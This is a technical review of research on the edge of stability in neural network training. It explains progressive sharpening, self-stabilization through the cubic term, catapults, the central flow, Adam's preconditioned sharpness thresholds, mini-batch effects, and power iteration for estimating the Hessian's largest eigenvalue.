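The cross-entropy loss may also cause sharpening itself. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness of a tiny classifier rises at every step until it passes 2/η. The classifier's margins, which measure how far each output is from the decision boundary, move towards zero, and this raises the curvature of the loss. As p goes from 0.99 to 0.5, p(1 − p) grows 25-fold, the reverse of the change that lowers sharpness late in training. The proof requires a learning rate of at least 0.9 and carefully chosen starting weights. An ordinary two-class network begins with outputs near zero, where p(1 − p) is already near its maximum, so this effect can add little sharpness.

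With cross-entropy over many classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of predicted probabilities. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1/50,000 when a language model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, and ½ when it splits the probability evenly between two. All else being equal, this part of the curvature therefore grows as the model learns to narrow down its predictions, which is the opposite of what the curvature account of warmup requires. Other parts of the Hessian change at the same time, so the net effect has to be measured.

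### When the rise appears

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, studied the conditions for sharpening rather than its source. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, each from a fixed initialization. On the fully connected network, they compared ten optimizers that weight past gradients differently, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards, for 200,000 steps each. They put the optimizers on a common scale by multiplying each learning rate by the total weight the optimizer gives to past gradients, which is 10 for ordinary momentum with β = 0.9.

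On this scale, the curves for all the optimizers nearly coincided until the edge of stability. At low learning rates, the sharpness ended below its initial value and the loss barely changed. At middle rates, the sharpness rose and the loss fell quickly. At high rates, the sharpness settled at a level that was inversely proportional to the learning rate and also depended on the optimizer.

Sharpening appeared only when the sharpness started below the level at which it later settled. A plain gradient descent run that starts with a sharpness of 10 should sharpen at η = 0.1, where the threshold is 20. At η = 0.4 the threshold is 5, so the sharpness has to fall or the run will diverge. A study that uses only high learning rates could therefore miss progressive sharpening, and a fall in sharpness early in training can simply mean that the learning rate was too high for the starting point.

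The runs at low learning rates appear to have stopped inside the early dip in sharpness that faster runs pass through before their sharpness rises. With plain gradient descent, 200,000 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁷ amount to a training time of 0.02, whereas the VGG needed about 15 units to finish. The sharpness traces of different runs also overlap when plotted against training time. The softening at low rates therefore does not show that a low learning rate makes a fully trained network flatter.

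Lee and Lee conclude that the shape of the rise is a "material property" of the network and the data, and that the optimizer only determines how much of the rise occurs in a run. The overlap between optimizers supports this but doesn't explain why the loss has that shape. The evidence also comes from one dataset and excludes optimizers such as Adam that rescale each parameter's update. Lee and Lee used large batches of 4,096 images, not full-batch training.

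### Why the rise ends at 2/η

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, sets out to explain why gradient descent is forced to the threshold from any starting point. The argument starts from the same one-step formula for the loss that Islamov and colleagues use. With dₖ for the k-th step and Dₖ for the average curvature along it, the formula reads

change in loss = −½|dₖ|²(2/η − Dₖ)

Adding this up over K steps makes all the intermediate losses cancel, which leaves

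Σ |dₖ|²(2/η − Dₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

where L₀ is the loss at the start and L_K the loss at the end. Let E be the sum of all the squared step lengths |dₖ|². Dividing by E gives

average of Dₖ = 2/η − 2(L₀ − L_K)/E

with longer steps counting for more in the average. The loss can't fall below its minimum, so L₀ − L_K has an upper limit. If the steps go on adding up and E grows without bound, the last term vanishes (provided the loss also stays bounded above) and the average curvature along the steps has to approach 2/η. Litman also shows that somewhere along each step the sharpness is at least as large as Dₖ, so the result carries over to the Hessian itself. In runs of a small network at four learning rates, the average did converge to 2/η within 4,000 steps.

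The result depends on E continuing to grow, which the argument doesn't guarantee. For example, suppose the loss is a parabola with a curvature of 50, the learning rate is 0.01, and training starts one unit from the minimum. The threshold is then 200 and the initial loss is 25. Each step halves the distance to the minimum, so the squared steps are ¼, ¹⁄₁₆ and so on, which sum to ⅓. The formula correctly gives an average curvature of 200 − 50/(⅓) = 50. Training converges while the curvature stays at 50, well below the threshold.

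The same thing happens early in network training. While the steps are small compared with the curvature, each one lowers the loss by about |dₖ|²/η, so the two terms on the right nearly cancel and the formula allows the average curvature to be close to zero. The formula restricts the average curvature only when the parameters travel a long way for little reduction in loss, as they do when bouncing between the walls of a valley. Litman's identity therefore explains why a run that keeps taking sizeable steps can't remain far below the threshold, but not how the weights or the data make the loss sharper to begin with.

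The theorem also assumes a loss with continuous second derivatives, so it does not cover ReLU networks unless they are smoothed. Litman acknowledges that it guarantees the curvature reaches 2/η but does not establish how long it stays there or how the loss falls in the meantime.

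## Why training survives at the threshold

On a quadratic loss, sharpness above 2/η produces oscillations that grow without bound. Real networks repeatedly cross this threshold and return below it, because the oscillations themselves lower the sharpness. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) traced this feedback to the cubic term in the loss's Taylor expansion, which a quadratic approximation omits.

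### How bouncing lowers the sharpness

A quadratic valley is equally steep-sided along its whole length. A simple valley that narrows is

L(x, y) = ½yx² − cy

where c is a small positive number. The curvature across the valley is y, so the walls get steeper as y increases. The floor, at x = 0, slopes gently down in the same direction because of the −cy term. Parameters that follow the floor downhill therefore drift into ever narrower ground, which is progressive sharpening in miniature.

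Away from the valley floor, the slope in y is ½x² − c. The ½x² comes from the cubic term yx², which a quadratic approximation replaces with a fixed curvature. When gradient descent bounces between the valley walls, its moves across the valley nearly cancel over two steps. But because ½x² is the same at x and −x, every bounce also adds a small push toward lower y, where the valley is wider. Once ½x² exceeds c, the parameters move out of the narrow part.

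The same thing happens on a general loss. Take a point θ on the valley floor and move a distance x along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(θ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + λxu + ½x²∇λ

The term λxu causes the bouncing. The term ½x²∇λ comes from the cubic part of the loss, and ∇λ is the gradient of the sharpness. Each step against the loss gradient therefore includes a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, whose size grows with the square of the bounce.

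Keeping track of x and λ alone gives the self-stabilization model:

x ← (1 − ηλ)x

λ ← λ + η(α − βx²)

The rule for x is the same as for a quadratic, except that λ now changes. The constant α = −∇L·∇λ is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and it is positive under progressive sharpening. The constant β = ½|∇λ|² sets how strongly the bouncing lowers the sharpness. (Damian and colleagues put the ½ next to x² instead of in β. Kalra and Barkeshli, who use the model with a rising learning rate, omit it.) The narrowing valley follows these equations exactly, with λ = y, α = c and β = ½.

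The two influences on λ cancel when |x| = √(α/β). Smaller bounces let the sharpness rise, and larger ones make it fall.

### One cycle, step by step

This example uses η = 0.1, so the threshold is 20, and starts just below it at λ = 19 with x = 0.05. Setting α = 5 and β = 500 puts the balance point at |x| = 0.1. These constants are illustrative and do not come from a network. The last column gives the extra loss from being on the valley wall instead of the floor.

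| Step | Sharpness λ | Size of the bounce, \|x\| | Extra loss, ½λx² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 0.041 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 21.8 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| 11 | 22.6 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 20.2 | 0.225 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 18.1 | 0.229 | 0.48 |
| 18 | 14.6 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 20.5 | 0.0008 | below 0.00001 |

Damian and colleagues divide the cycle into four stages. During the approach, the sharpness rises by about 0.4 per step and passes 20 at step 3, while the bounces shrink slightly.

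Then the oscillation grows. Each step now multiplies x by a number slightly below −1, so the next bounce is 2% larger than the one before. The sharpness keeps rising because the bounces are still smaller than 0.1. They pass that size at step 11, when the sharpness peaks at 22.6 and each bounce is 26% larger than the last.

The sharpness falls much faster than it rises because the downward pull grows with x². It drops by 0.3 in the first step after the peak and by 2.0 in the fourth. The extra loss peaks at step 14, at thirty times its value when the sharpness crossed the threshold. Anyone watching only the loss would therefore see the spike after the sharpness had begun to fall.

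Training becomes stable again at step 15, when the sharpness falls below 20. The bounces are still more than twice the balance size, so the sharpness keeps falling to 14.6. The bounces then die away, and the sharpness climbs by 0.5 per step until it crosses 20 again at step 30. Measured sharpness curves have the same sawtooth shape, with slow rises and sudden drops.

### Why the swings settle down

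The model diverges in the second cycle of this run. The bounces have shrunk to 0.0008 by the time the sharpness crosses the threshold, about fifty times smaller than at the first crossing. They need 16 steps to grow back past 0.1, and the sharpness keeps rising during those steps, reaching 27.8 at step 46. At that sharpness each bounce is about 1.8 times the last, and the correction is so strong that the curvature falls to −10 by step 50. Negative curvature makes x grow without changing sign, which pushes λ down further, so x grows even faster.

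In the real networks that Damian and colleagues trained, however, the bounces settled at the balance size and the sharpness at 2/η after a few cycles. These were a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer trained on sentences labelled by sentiment, all with squared error. A fuller version of the model, in which α and β change along the path and the effect of an old push on the sharpness can fade, closely predicted the loss and the sharpness.

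*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) shows that when everything changes slowly from one step to the next, the bare model repeats the same swing indefinitely, like the populations in a predator–prey model. Smaller effects decide whether the swings shrink or widen. Berthier's example is a valley ½(y + ζx)x², in which ζ makes one wall steeper than the other. The swings shrink if ζ² is above 2/9 and widen if it is below, so they widen in a symmetric valley, where ζ = 0. Neural networks always seem to damp their swings while only one direction is unstable, but Berthier leaves open which feature of their loss is responsible.

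Training can also diverge if the bounce is too small at the second crossing. In another of Berthier's examples, nothing pushes the parameters across the valley, so x decays almost to zero during the stable phase. The sharpness then rises far past 2/η before the oscillation is large enough to counteract it, and the feedback is so strong when it starts that the run diverges. Berthier conjectures that orderly behaviour at the edge needs some disturbance across the valley, such as a slope, noise or even rounding error. Ordinary training has many such disturbances.

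### Catapults

The runs described so far start below the threshold and gradually reach it. In a catapult, training starts above the threshold because the learning rate is too high for the initial weights. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same feedback can keep such a run from diverging.

They solved the case of a network with one hidden layer of n linear units, trained with squared error on a single example whose input is 1 and whose target is 0. The network's output f and its curvature λ then follow two exact equations:

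f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

Strictly, λ here is the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix built from the gradients of the outputs. In wide networks it behaves much like the sharpness. The output now plays the role of x. It grows when ηλ is above 2, and its square changes the curvature. There is no counterpart of α, so nothing pushes the curvature back up, and the catapult happens only once.

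With λ₀ for the initial curvature, the outcome depends on the learning rate:

- Below 2/λ₀, the curvature hardly moves in a wide network and training converges nearby.
- Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the output and the loss grow until f² is comparable to n. The curvature then drops below 2/η and training converges in a flatter place.
- Above 4/λ₀, the factor ηλ − 4 is positive, so the growing output raises the curvature instead of lowering it, and both run away.

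*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates a catapult with the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)², which also served as a small model of progressive sharpening. Its minima lie along the curve uv = 1, and the curvature across that curve is u² + v². This is 2 at u = v = 1, but about 16 at u = 4, v = ¼. Suppose training starts close to that sharp minimum, at u = 4 and v = 0.3, with η = 0.2, so the threshold is 10. The loss starts at 0.02, rises to about 16 over five steps, and drops to 0.03 on the sixth. The weights end up near 0.75 and 1.33, where the curvature is about 2.3, well below the threshold.

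Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the same three regimes in practical networks, including a fully connected one trained on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The spike in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. For networks with ReLU units, the upper limit on the learning rate was about 12/λ₀, higher than in the solvable model and six times the limit for a quadratic. Training that starts well above the quadratic limit therefore need not fail. However, all of these experiments used squared error, and the team left the softmax outputs that language models use to later work.

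A catapult fails when the oscillation grows too fast for the correction to contain it. In the worked run, raising the starting sharpness from 19 to 40, twice the threshold, makes the first oscillations triple in size at every step. The correction then arrives all at once and overshoots, and the cubic model's curvature is −61 by step 4. Real losses can curve differently that far from the minimum, so the exact value means little, but the cubic model is clearly no longer reliable by then.

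Large pretraining runs also show sudden loss spikes, which may be catapults. Google dealt with spikes while training PaLM, its 2022 language model, by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some data. Researchers have proposed several other causes, including runaway growth in the numbers that attention computes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists the cause of these spikes as an open question, so a spike in a loss curve is not by itself evidence that the sharpness had crossed its limit.

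### Averaging out the oscillation

Predicting each bounce is difficult, and often pointless if the aim is to know where training will end up. In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues therefore average the bounces away. Over a few steps the average of x is zero, which removes the bouncing term from the gradient. The average of x² is not zero, so the pull toward flatter regions survives. The averaged path, which they call the central flow, is

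dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇λ)

where one unit of time t is one step of gradient descent and σ² is the average of x².

Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² takes the one value that keeps the sharpness from rising, which is α/β in the notation of the cubic model. In the worked run this is 0.01, the square of the balance size. Computing the central flow therefore doesn't require tracking individual bounces, only how strongly descent raises the sharpness and how effectively the bounces lower it.

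Choosing σ² this way is equivalent to removing the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness and following the rest. The learning rate therefore sets the speed and also keeps the flow out of regions sharper than 2/η. The loss along the central flow never rises, but it falls more slowly than it would without this limit on sharpness. Real training has a higher loss than the flow because the parameters oscillate around it. With one unstable direction, the difference averages σ²/η, or 0.1 in the worked run.

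Cohen and colleagues tested the equation on six networks: a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images, and an LSTM (an older recurrent design), a transformer and a Mamba model on a synthetic sorting task. They ran gradient descent and the central flow from the same initial weights. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow drifted far away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the oscillations. This strongly supports the cubic account, because the two flows differ only in the feedback term.

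The flow matches gradient descent less closely at higher learning rates, because errors build up faster. At very high rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges partway through training, which the flow never does. ReLU units, large spikes and cross-entropy loss also make the match worse, though the team has no satisfactory explanation for the effect of cross-entropy. Following the flow requires third derivatives of the loss, so the tests cover only small networks and full-batch training.

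The 2024 derivation was heuristic. Berthier later derived the same equation as the limit of gradient descent in a very steep valley, through a formal calculation rather than a proof. In that limit, the bounces are fastest, the rise and fall of the sharpness is slower, and progress along the valley is slowest. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, show that the central flow averages over both the bounces and the sharpness cycle, and they derive versions for momentum and Adam.

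Averaging so much holds the modeled sharpness at exactly 2/η, so it never overshoots. *Edge Flow* (2026) keeps the lag between the sharpness and the bounces, so it reproduces the overshoot and the damped swings that follow. In real training, the sharpness settles slightly above 2/η once several eigenvalues have reached the edge, and *Edge Flow* reproduces part of this gap.

### Where the cubic model stops working

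The two-variable model assumes that only one direction is unstable, that this direction turns slowly, and that the cubic approximation is accurate enough over the distance of a bounce. Damian and colleagues require the second-largest eigenvalue to stay clearly below 2/η. This holds only for a while. In a vision transformer that Cohen and colleagues trained with η = 0.01, one eigenvalue was at the edge from about step 2,900 to step 3,600, when a second joined it.

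With two eigenvalues at the edge, the sharpness no longer has a well-defined gradient, because the "sharpest direction" could be any direction in a plane. The oscillations also become more erratic and stop dying out. According to Berthier, holding both eigenvalues down requires the oscillations to have, on average, a certain spread in each direction of the plane. But at any moment the parameters oscillate along a single line, and usually no single line produces the right spread. The line has to keep changing, so the oscillations persist. In a small network Berthier trained on CIFAR-10, the oscillations faded while one eigenvalue was at the edge and settled at a larger size after the second reached it.

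The central flow handles this case by replacing σ² with a matrix that describes the spread in all the unstable directions. It therefore applies more widely than the two-variable model, though it leaves out the details of the cycle.

Damian and colleagues' proof that their fuller equations track gradient descent also covers only a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α), under conditions that they checked in their networks. The quantity η√α has to be small, and it is about 0.22 in the worked run, so that run's constants are useful for illustrating one cycle but not for predicting the next accurately. The theorem also assumes a limit on how fast the third derivatives can change. Some of the team's experiments broke that condition, especially those with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, and the team needed a more general set of equations for them.

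### Which examples the network learns

The pull toward flatter regions changes where the parameters go, so it can also change what the network learns. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of automobiles and trucks. They trained a network with two hidden layers by full-batch gradient descent on squared error until the sharpness reached 2/η, then continued the run in two copies. One copy kept the learning rate of 0.01 and stayed at the edge of stability. The other halved the learning rate, which doubled the threshold and took training away from the edge until the sharpness reached the new threshold.

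They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, mislabelled images, and unusual images made by pushing typical ones away from the opposite class. At equal training time, the copy at the edge had a lower loss on the unusual and mislabelled images, while the copy that left the edge had a lower loss on the typical and boundary images. These losses are medians over five random initializations.

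The central flow makes such a trade-off unsurprising. Its extra push along −∇λ, toward lower sharpness, lowers the loss of any group of examples whose own loss falls in that direction. But the push must raise the total training loss, since progressive sharpening means that the total loss falls toward higher sharpness. At any given moment, then, the push raises the loss on some examples by more than it lowers the loss on others.

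Kwag and colleagues identify two conditions for a group of images to gain an advantage. Its gradient must align with the sharpest direction and must not fade. To test alignment, they moved each unusual image by the same distance in a random direction instead of a shared one. The group's alignment collapsed and its advantage largely disappeared. To test persistence, they switched to cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. The advantage passed to the mislabelled images, which the network kept getting wrong.

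The pattern is weaker in unaltered images. Across the 10,000 training images, the correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the sharpest direction was −0.11 before the edge and 0.39 at it. Which group benefits also depends on the data. In a cat-and-dog version of the task, it was the boundary images. There are hints that staying at the edge makes a network more robust on whichever group dominates, but they come from tests with a single random seed.

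The trade-off also appeared with other architectures and optimizers, and on a two-class version of ImageNet, a larger image dataset. It weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be weak in language models, where every token in the vocabulary is a class.

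## Sharpness under Adam and mini-batches, and how it is measured at scale

Most of the evidence for the edge of stability comes from full-batch gradient descent on networks small enough for repeated Hessian calculations. Language-model developers use Adam and mini-batches to train models with billions of parameters. Adam changes which curvature limits the learning rate. Mini-batches lower the sharpness at which training settles, and any kind of curvature is hard to measure in models this large.

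### Preconditioned sharpness

Adam divides each parameter's update by its own number, p = √v̂ + ε. Suppose for now that these divisors stay fixed, and let R be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√p. Leaving out the bias correction, Adam's step is

θ ← θ − ηR²m

where m is the running mean of the gradient. Now measure every parameter in new units, φ = R⁻¹θ. By the chain rule, the gradient in these units is Rg, where g is the ordinary gradient, and the Hessian is RHR. Its entry for parameters i and j is the ordinary entry divided by √(pᵢpⱼ). Multiplying Adam's step by R⁻¹ gives

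φ ← φ − ηRm

Rm is the running mean of the rescaled gradients, so this is gradient descent with momentum on the rescaled loss. Preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of RHR. Its threshold is that of Polyak momentum, (2 + 2β)/η, divided by 1 − β₁ because Adam multiplies each new gradient by that factor:

(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

At β₁ = 0.9 the threshold is 38/η. It would be 2/η without momentum and 78/η at β₁ = 0.95.

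In the valley with curvatures 20 and 1, the gradient at (1, 1) is (20, 1). After one step √v̂ is also (20, 1), so the rescaled Hessian has 20/20 and 1/1 on its diagonal. The rescaling has turned the valley into a round bowl with a preconditioned sharpness of 1, but only because the valley's axes line up with the parameter axes. If we rotate the valley by 45 degrees, the gradient at the same point in the valley becomes about (14.8, 13.4). Dividing by two nearly equal numbers barely changes the valley's shape, and the rescaled Hessian has eigenvalues of about 1.42 and 0.07, still a ratio of 20.

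Real Hessians are not diagonal, so Gilmer and colleagues expected curvature to limit Adam much as it limits gradient descent. In a small 2021 test, they tracked the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian and found that it adapted to the warmup schedule, although their formula ignored momentum.

Preconditioned sharpness is on a different scale from ordinary sharpness. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies the sharpness by 100 but leaves both the preconditioned sharpness and Adam's steps unchanged. Preconditioned sharpness is often large because the gradients of individual parameters are tiny. At OLMo 2's peak learning rate of 3·10⁻⁴, the threshold is about 127,000.

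*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same condition from a separate stability analysis. It treats momentum as a second preconditioner that multiplies the Hessian by (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), which is 1/19 at the usual β₁ = 0.9, and compares the largest eigenvalue of the result with 2/η.

Kalra and colleagues show that weight decay of strength γ changes the threshold to (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), but with η = 3·10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.1 the change is less than 0.002%. Adam's bias correction matters more, but only early in training. Kalra and colleagues include the factor 1 − β₁ᵗ in the divisor, which makes the preconditioned sharpness at step 1 ten times higher than with √v̂ alone. The factor passes 0.99 by step 44, well before a typical warmup ends.

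### How Adam behaves at its threshold

The derivation holds the divisors fixed, but Adam updates them at every step. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether the threshold still applies. They trained networks with Adam on full batches and found that the preconditioned sharpness typically settled at the predicted threshold, 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. They call this regime the adaptive edge of stability. Mini-batch training behaved similarly, especially at larger batch sizes.

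They also found that Adam can keep moving into regions of higher curvature because its preconditioner adapts to compensate, whereas gradient descent cannot stay in regions much sharper than 2/η.

A parabola with curvature λ shows how this is possible. Suppose the parameter bounces between s and −s. The gradient has size λs at every step, so √v̂ settles at λs (ignoring ε). The preconditioned curvature is then λ/(λs) = 1/s, which doesn't depend on λ. If s is smaller than η/38, 1/s is above the threshold of 38/η and the bounce grows; if s is larger, the bounce shrinks. Adam can therefore keep bouncing at a size of about η/38 on a parabola of any steepness, while gradient descent diverges once λ exceeds 2/η.

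Adam can also regain stability without moving to a flatter region, because larger gradients raise √v̂, which shrinks its steps. It can therefore train in sharp regions, although the extra loss from bouncing, ½λs², still grows with λ.

Adam's preconditioner adjusts faster when gradients grow than when they shrink. With β₂ = 0.999, a single gradient 100 times the usual size immediately more than triples √v̂. If gradients drop to almost nothing, √v̂ takes about 1,400 steps to halve, and the preconditioned sharpness rises during those steps even if the Hessian doesn't change.

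Preconditioned sharpness can therefore stay steady while ordinary sharpness rises, and it can fall because gradients grow rather than because the loss flattens. In the curvature account of warmup, sharpness is too high early in training. For Adam, this could mean that the loss curves strongly or that the divisors are small, and distinguishing the two requires measuring both kinds of sharpness.

The 2022 experiments were also small by current standards. According to *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2026), researchers had verified the theory on models of up to about 25 million parameters.

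### One formula for many optimizers

Lee and Lee combine these thresholds in a single condition, ηSΓ < 2. S is the sharpness, preconditioned if the optimizer rescales its updates. Γ describes how the optimizer responds to a gradient that flips sign at every step, and for common optimizers it is the alternating sum of the weights they give to current and past gradients. Adam's weights at β₁ = 0.9 are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, so

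Γ = 0.1 − 0.09 + 0.081 − … = 1/19

and the threshold is 2 · 19/η = 38/η. Plain gradient descent has Γ = 1, which gives 2/η. Some less common optimizers first become unstable through a slower oscillation, in which case Γ is the response at that frequency.

The condition is exact on a quadratic with fixed divisors. To test it on a real loss, Lee and Lee trained their five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimizers at five learning rates each. Across all the runs, the sharpness settled at between 0.79 and 21.07 times the threshold. Adam and Polyak momentum stayed close to the threshold, while the worst case was AdaGrad, whose divisor accumulates the squares of all past gradients.

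Because updates often miss the sharpest direction, they propose a second quantity, the realized edge of stability, which uses the step that the optimizer actually takes:

ζ = 1 + ΔL / (η g·u)

Here u is the update direction, and ΔL is the resulting change in the loss. The product η g·u is the fall in the loss predicted from the slope alone. ζ is 0 if the loss falls by exactly that much, 1 if curvature cancels the whole fall, and above 1 if the loss rises.

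| Optimizer | Sharpness as a multiple of the threshold | Realized edge, ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Polyak momentum | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Adam | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Adam with decoupled weight decay (AdamW) | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| AdaGrad | 21.07 | 1.00 |

These values are medians over the part of training near the threshold, and AdaGrad's are for its most extreme case. The agreement in the last column follows partly from Litman's identity, by which the gain from the slope and the loss from curvature nearly cancel on average at the edge. Comparing the columns is more informative, because it shows how far each optimizer avoids the sharpest direction. Adam does not always step along that direction, and Lee and Lee find that its two values agree because two corrections offset each other.

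### Why sharpness settles lower with mini-batches

A mini-batch step follows the slope of the loss on a few examples, and that loss can curve much more strongly than the average loss over all the data.

Suppose there are eight training examples, and the loss on each depends only on its own parameter, with curvature a. The full loss averages all eight, so its sharpness is a/8. With a batch of one, each step uses only one example, so training is stable only if a is below 2/η. With a batch of b examples, the limit on a rises to 2b/η.

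Now let η = 0.025, so 2/η is 80. The highest stable sharpness of the full loss depends on the batch size:

| Batch size | Highest stable sharpness of the full loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 |
| 8 (all the data) | 80 |

Examples in a real dataset share parameters and pull them in overlapping directions, so the differences between batch sizes are smaller, but the pattern is the same. When Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained with mini-batches, the sharpness did not flatten out at any fixed value, and it depended strongly on the learning rate and batch size. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 1/200. The sharpness levelled off below the threshold of 400, and the plateau was lower for smaller batches.

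They propose that a different quantity settles at 2/η, which they call Batch Sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[|g_B|²]

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a mini-batch B, and E is the average over random batches. This quantity measures how strongly each mini-batch's loss curves along its own gradient. In the example with eight parameters, it equals a/b, so it reaches 2/η exactly when training becomes unstable.

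In their experiments on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, Batch Sharpness rose and then hovered at 2/η for every batch size and learning rate they tested. They saw the same with other architectures, with 32,000 images and on a dataset of photographed house numbers.

A plateau at 2/η is only weak evidence that Batch Sharpness is linked to instability, because mini-batch training also oscillates from gradient noise, even where the loss is flat. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that another ratio, built from the noisy gradients and the full Hessian, sits near 2/η whenever training oscillates for any reason. They therefore changed the learning rate or the batch size in the middle of training. If Batch Sharpness had not yet reached 2/η, the oscillations grew a little and training quickly settled, but if it had, the loss went through a catapult. This test is the mini-batch counterpart of cutting the learning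 rate in the full-batch experiments, and it gives much stronger evidence of the link than the plateau does.

Batch Sharpness is an average over batches, so a run of unusually sharp batches can also set off a catapult at a constant learning rate. The sharpness then drops and starts to climb again.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* explains the lower plateau by adding noise to the self-stabilization model. In that model, the sharpness stops changing once the squared bounce x² averages α/β. Noise in the gradient adds to x² at every step. To keep the average at α/β, the bounces therefore have to shrink a little between kicks, which requires a sharpness below 2/η. In the notation of the cubic model used earlier, the gap is

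ηβσ² / (2α)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. (The paper defines β as twice as large and so has a 4 in place of the 2.) With the constants of the earlier worked run and σ = 0.25, the formula puts the sharpness about 0.3 below the threshold of 20. A batch a quarter of the size doubles σ, and the gap grows to about 1.25. Tests with fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 agreed with the predicted gaps. The derivation covers one unstable direction and treats the noise as a modest disturbance, so it is less reliable for very small batches.

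Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, locate the limit elsewhere. They ask when noise makes the average squared error grow, and find that the answer depends on all the large curvatures together. Their measure, the noise kernel norm K, is 0 for full batches and 1 at the point of instability. For small learning rates it is approximately

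K ≈ (η / 2B) · (sum of the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel)

where B is the batch size. Many moderate curvatures can therefore destabilize training while the largest is still safe. If the B largest eigenvalues all equal 1/η, half the usual threshold, K is already at least 1. In the example with eight parameters, this approximation gives the same limits as Batch Sharpness for batches smaller than the dataset.

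Agarwala and Pennington trained a fully connected network on 2,500 handwritten digits. At moderate learning rates with a batch size of 1, K rose above 1 once, then fell and stayed below 1, rather than constantly hovering around the threshold as sharpness does in full-batch training. The final training loss was lowest when K ended between about 0.6 and 0.8. The largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which they used as a proxy for sharpness, predicted the final loss poorly.

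They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with momentum, a cosine schedule and batches of 128. An estimate of K stayed on the order of 1 while the base learning rate varied by a factor of 100. Their theory assumes squared error, and on ImageNet with cross-entropy the approximation captured some of the behaviour but was not accurate.

The theories also differ on how sharpness rises before the plateau. In the noisy version of self-stabilization, sharpness rises at the same average speed as with full batches but stops earlier. Agarwala and Pennington argue that noise slows the rise itself, most strongly for the largest eigenvalues, and call this conservative sharpening. In their solvable model, smaller batches make sharpness rise faster at first and then level off sooner. Low sharpness in a small-batch run therefore does not prove that training has reached a limit.

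All three theories describe SGD, so they do not directly give a limit for transformers trained with Adam. The noise also falls as batches grow, and language models such as OLMo 2 are trained with very large ones. Large batches should bring training closer to the full-batch result, as the 2022 experiments with Adam found. Kalra and colleagues likewise report that a transformer's preconditioned sharpness stayed at Adam's threshold when each batch had about a million tokens.

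### Hessian-vector products and power iteration

Finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue does not require the whole matrix, only its products with chosen vectors. To get the product Hv, take the dot product of the gradient with a fixed vector v and differentiate the result:

Hv = ∇(g · v)

The product of the loss Hessian and a vector v measures how the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Computing it takes about two backward passes, and the result is a vector with as many entries as the gradient.

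Power iteration uses these products to find the sharpest direction:

1. Start with a random vector of length 1.
2. Multiply it by the Hessian.
3. Rescale the result to length 1.
4. Estimate the sharpness as vᵀHv, and repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Each multiplication by the Hessian stretches the component of v along the sharpest direction more than the others, so v gradually aligns with that direction. In the rotated valley, whose Hessian has 10.5 on the diagonal and 9.5 elsewhere, the true sharpness is 20. If v starts at (1, 0), the first estimate is 10.5. One multiplication raises it to 19.95, and a second raises it to 19.9999.

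The method was fast there because the second eigenvalue is one-twentieth of the first. In networks, several eigenvalues can be close together, especially at the edge of stability. If the second eigenvalue is 90% of the first, each multiplication shrinks the unwanted component by only 10% relative to the sharpest one. A random starting vector is also almost perpendicular to the sharpest direction. With seven billion parameters, their typical overlap is about 1 in 84,000, and making up the difference at 10% per step takes about 110 multiplications.

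Lanczos iteration usually needs fewer Hessian-vector products than power iteration because it uses all the vectors computed so far, rather than only the latest, to build a small matrix whose largest eigenvalue approximates the sharpness. However, the common versions store every vector, and one vector for a seven-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

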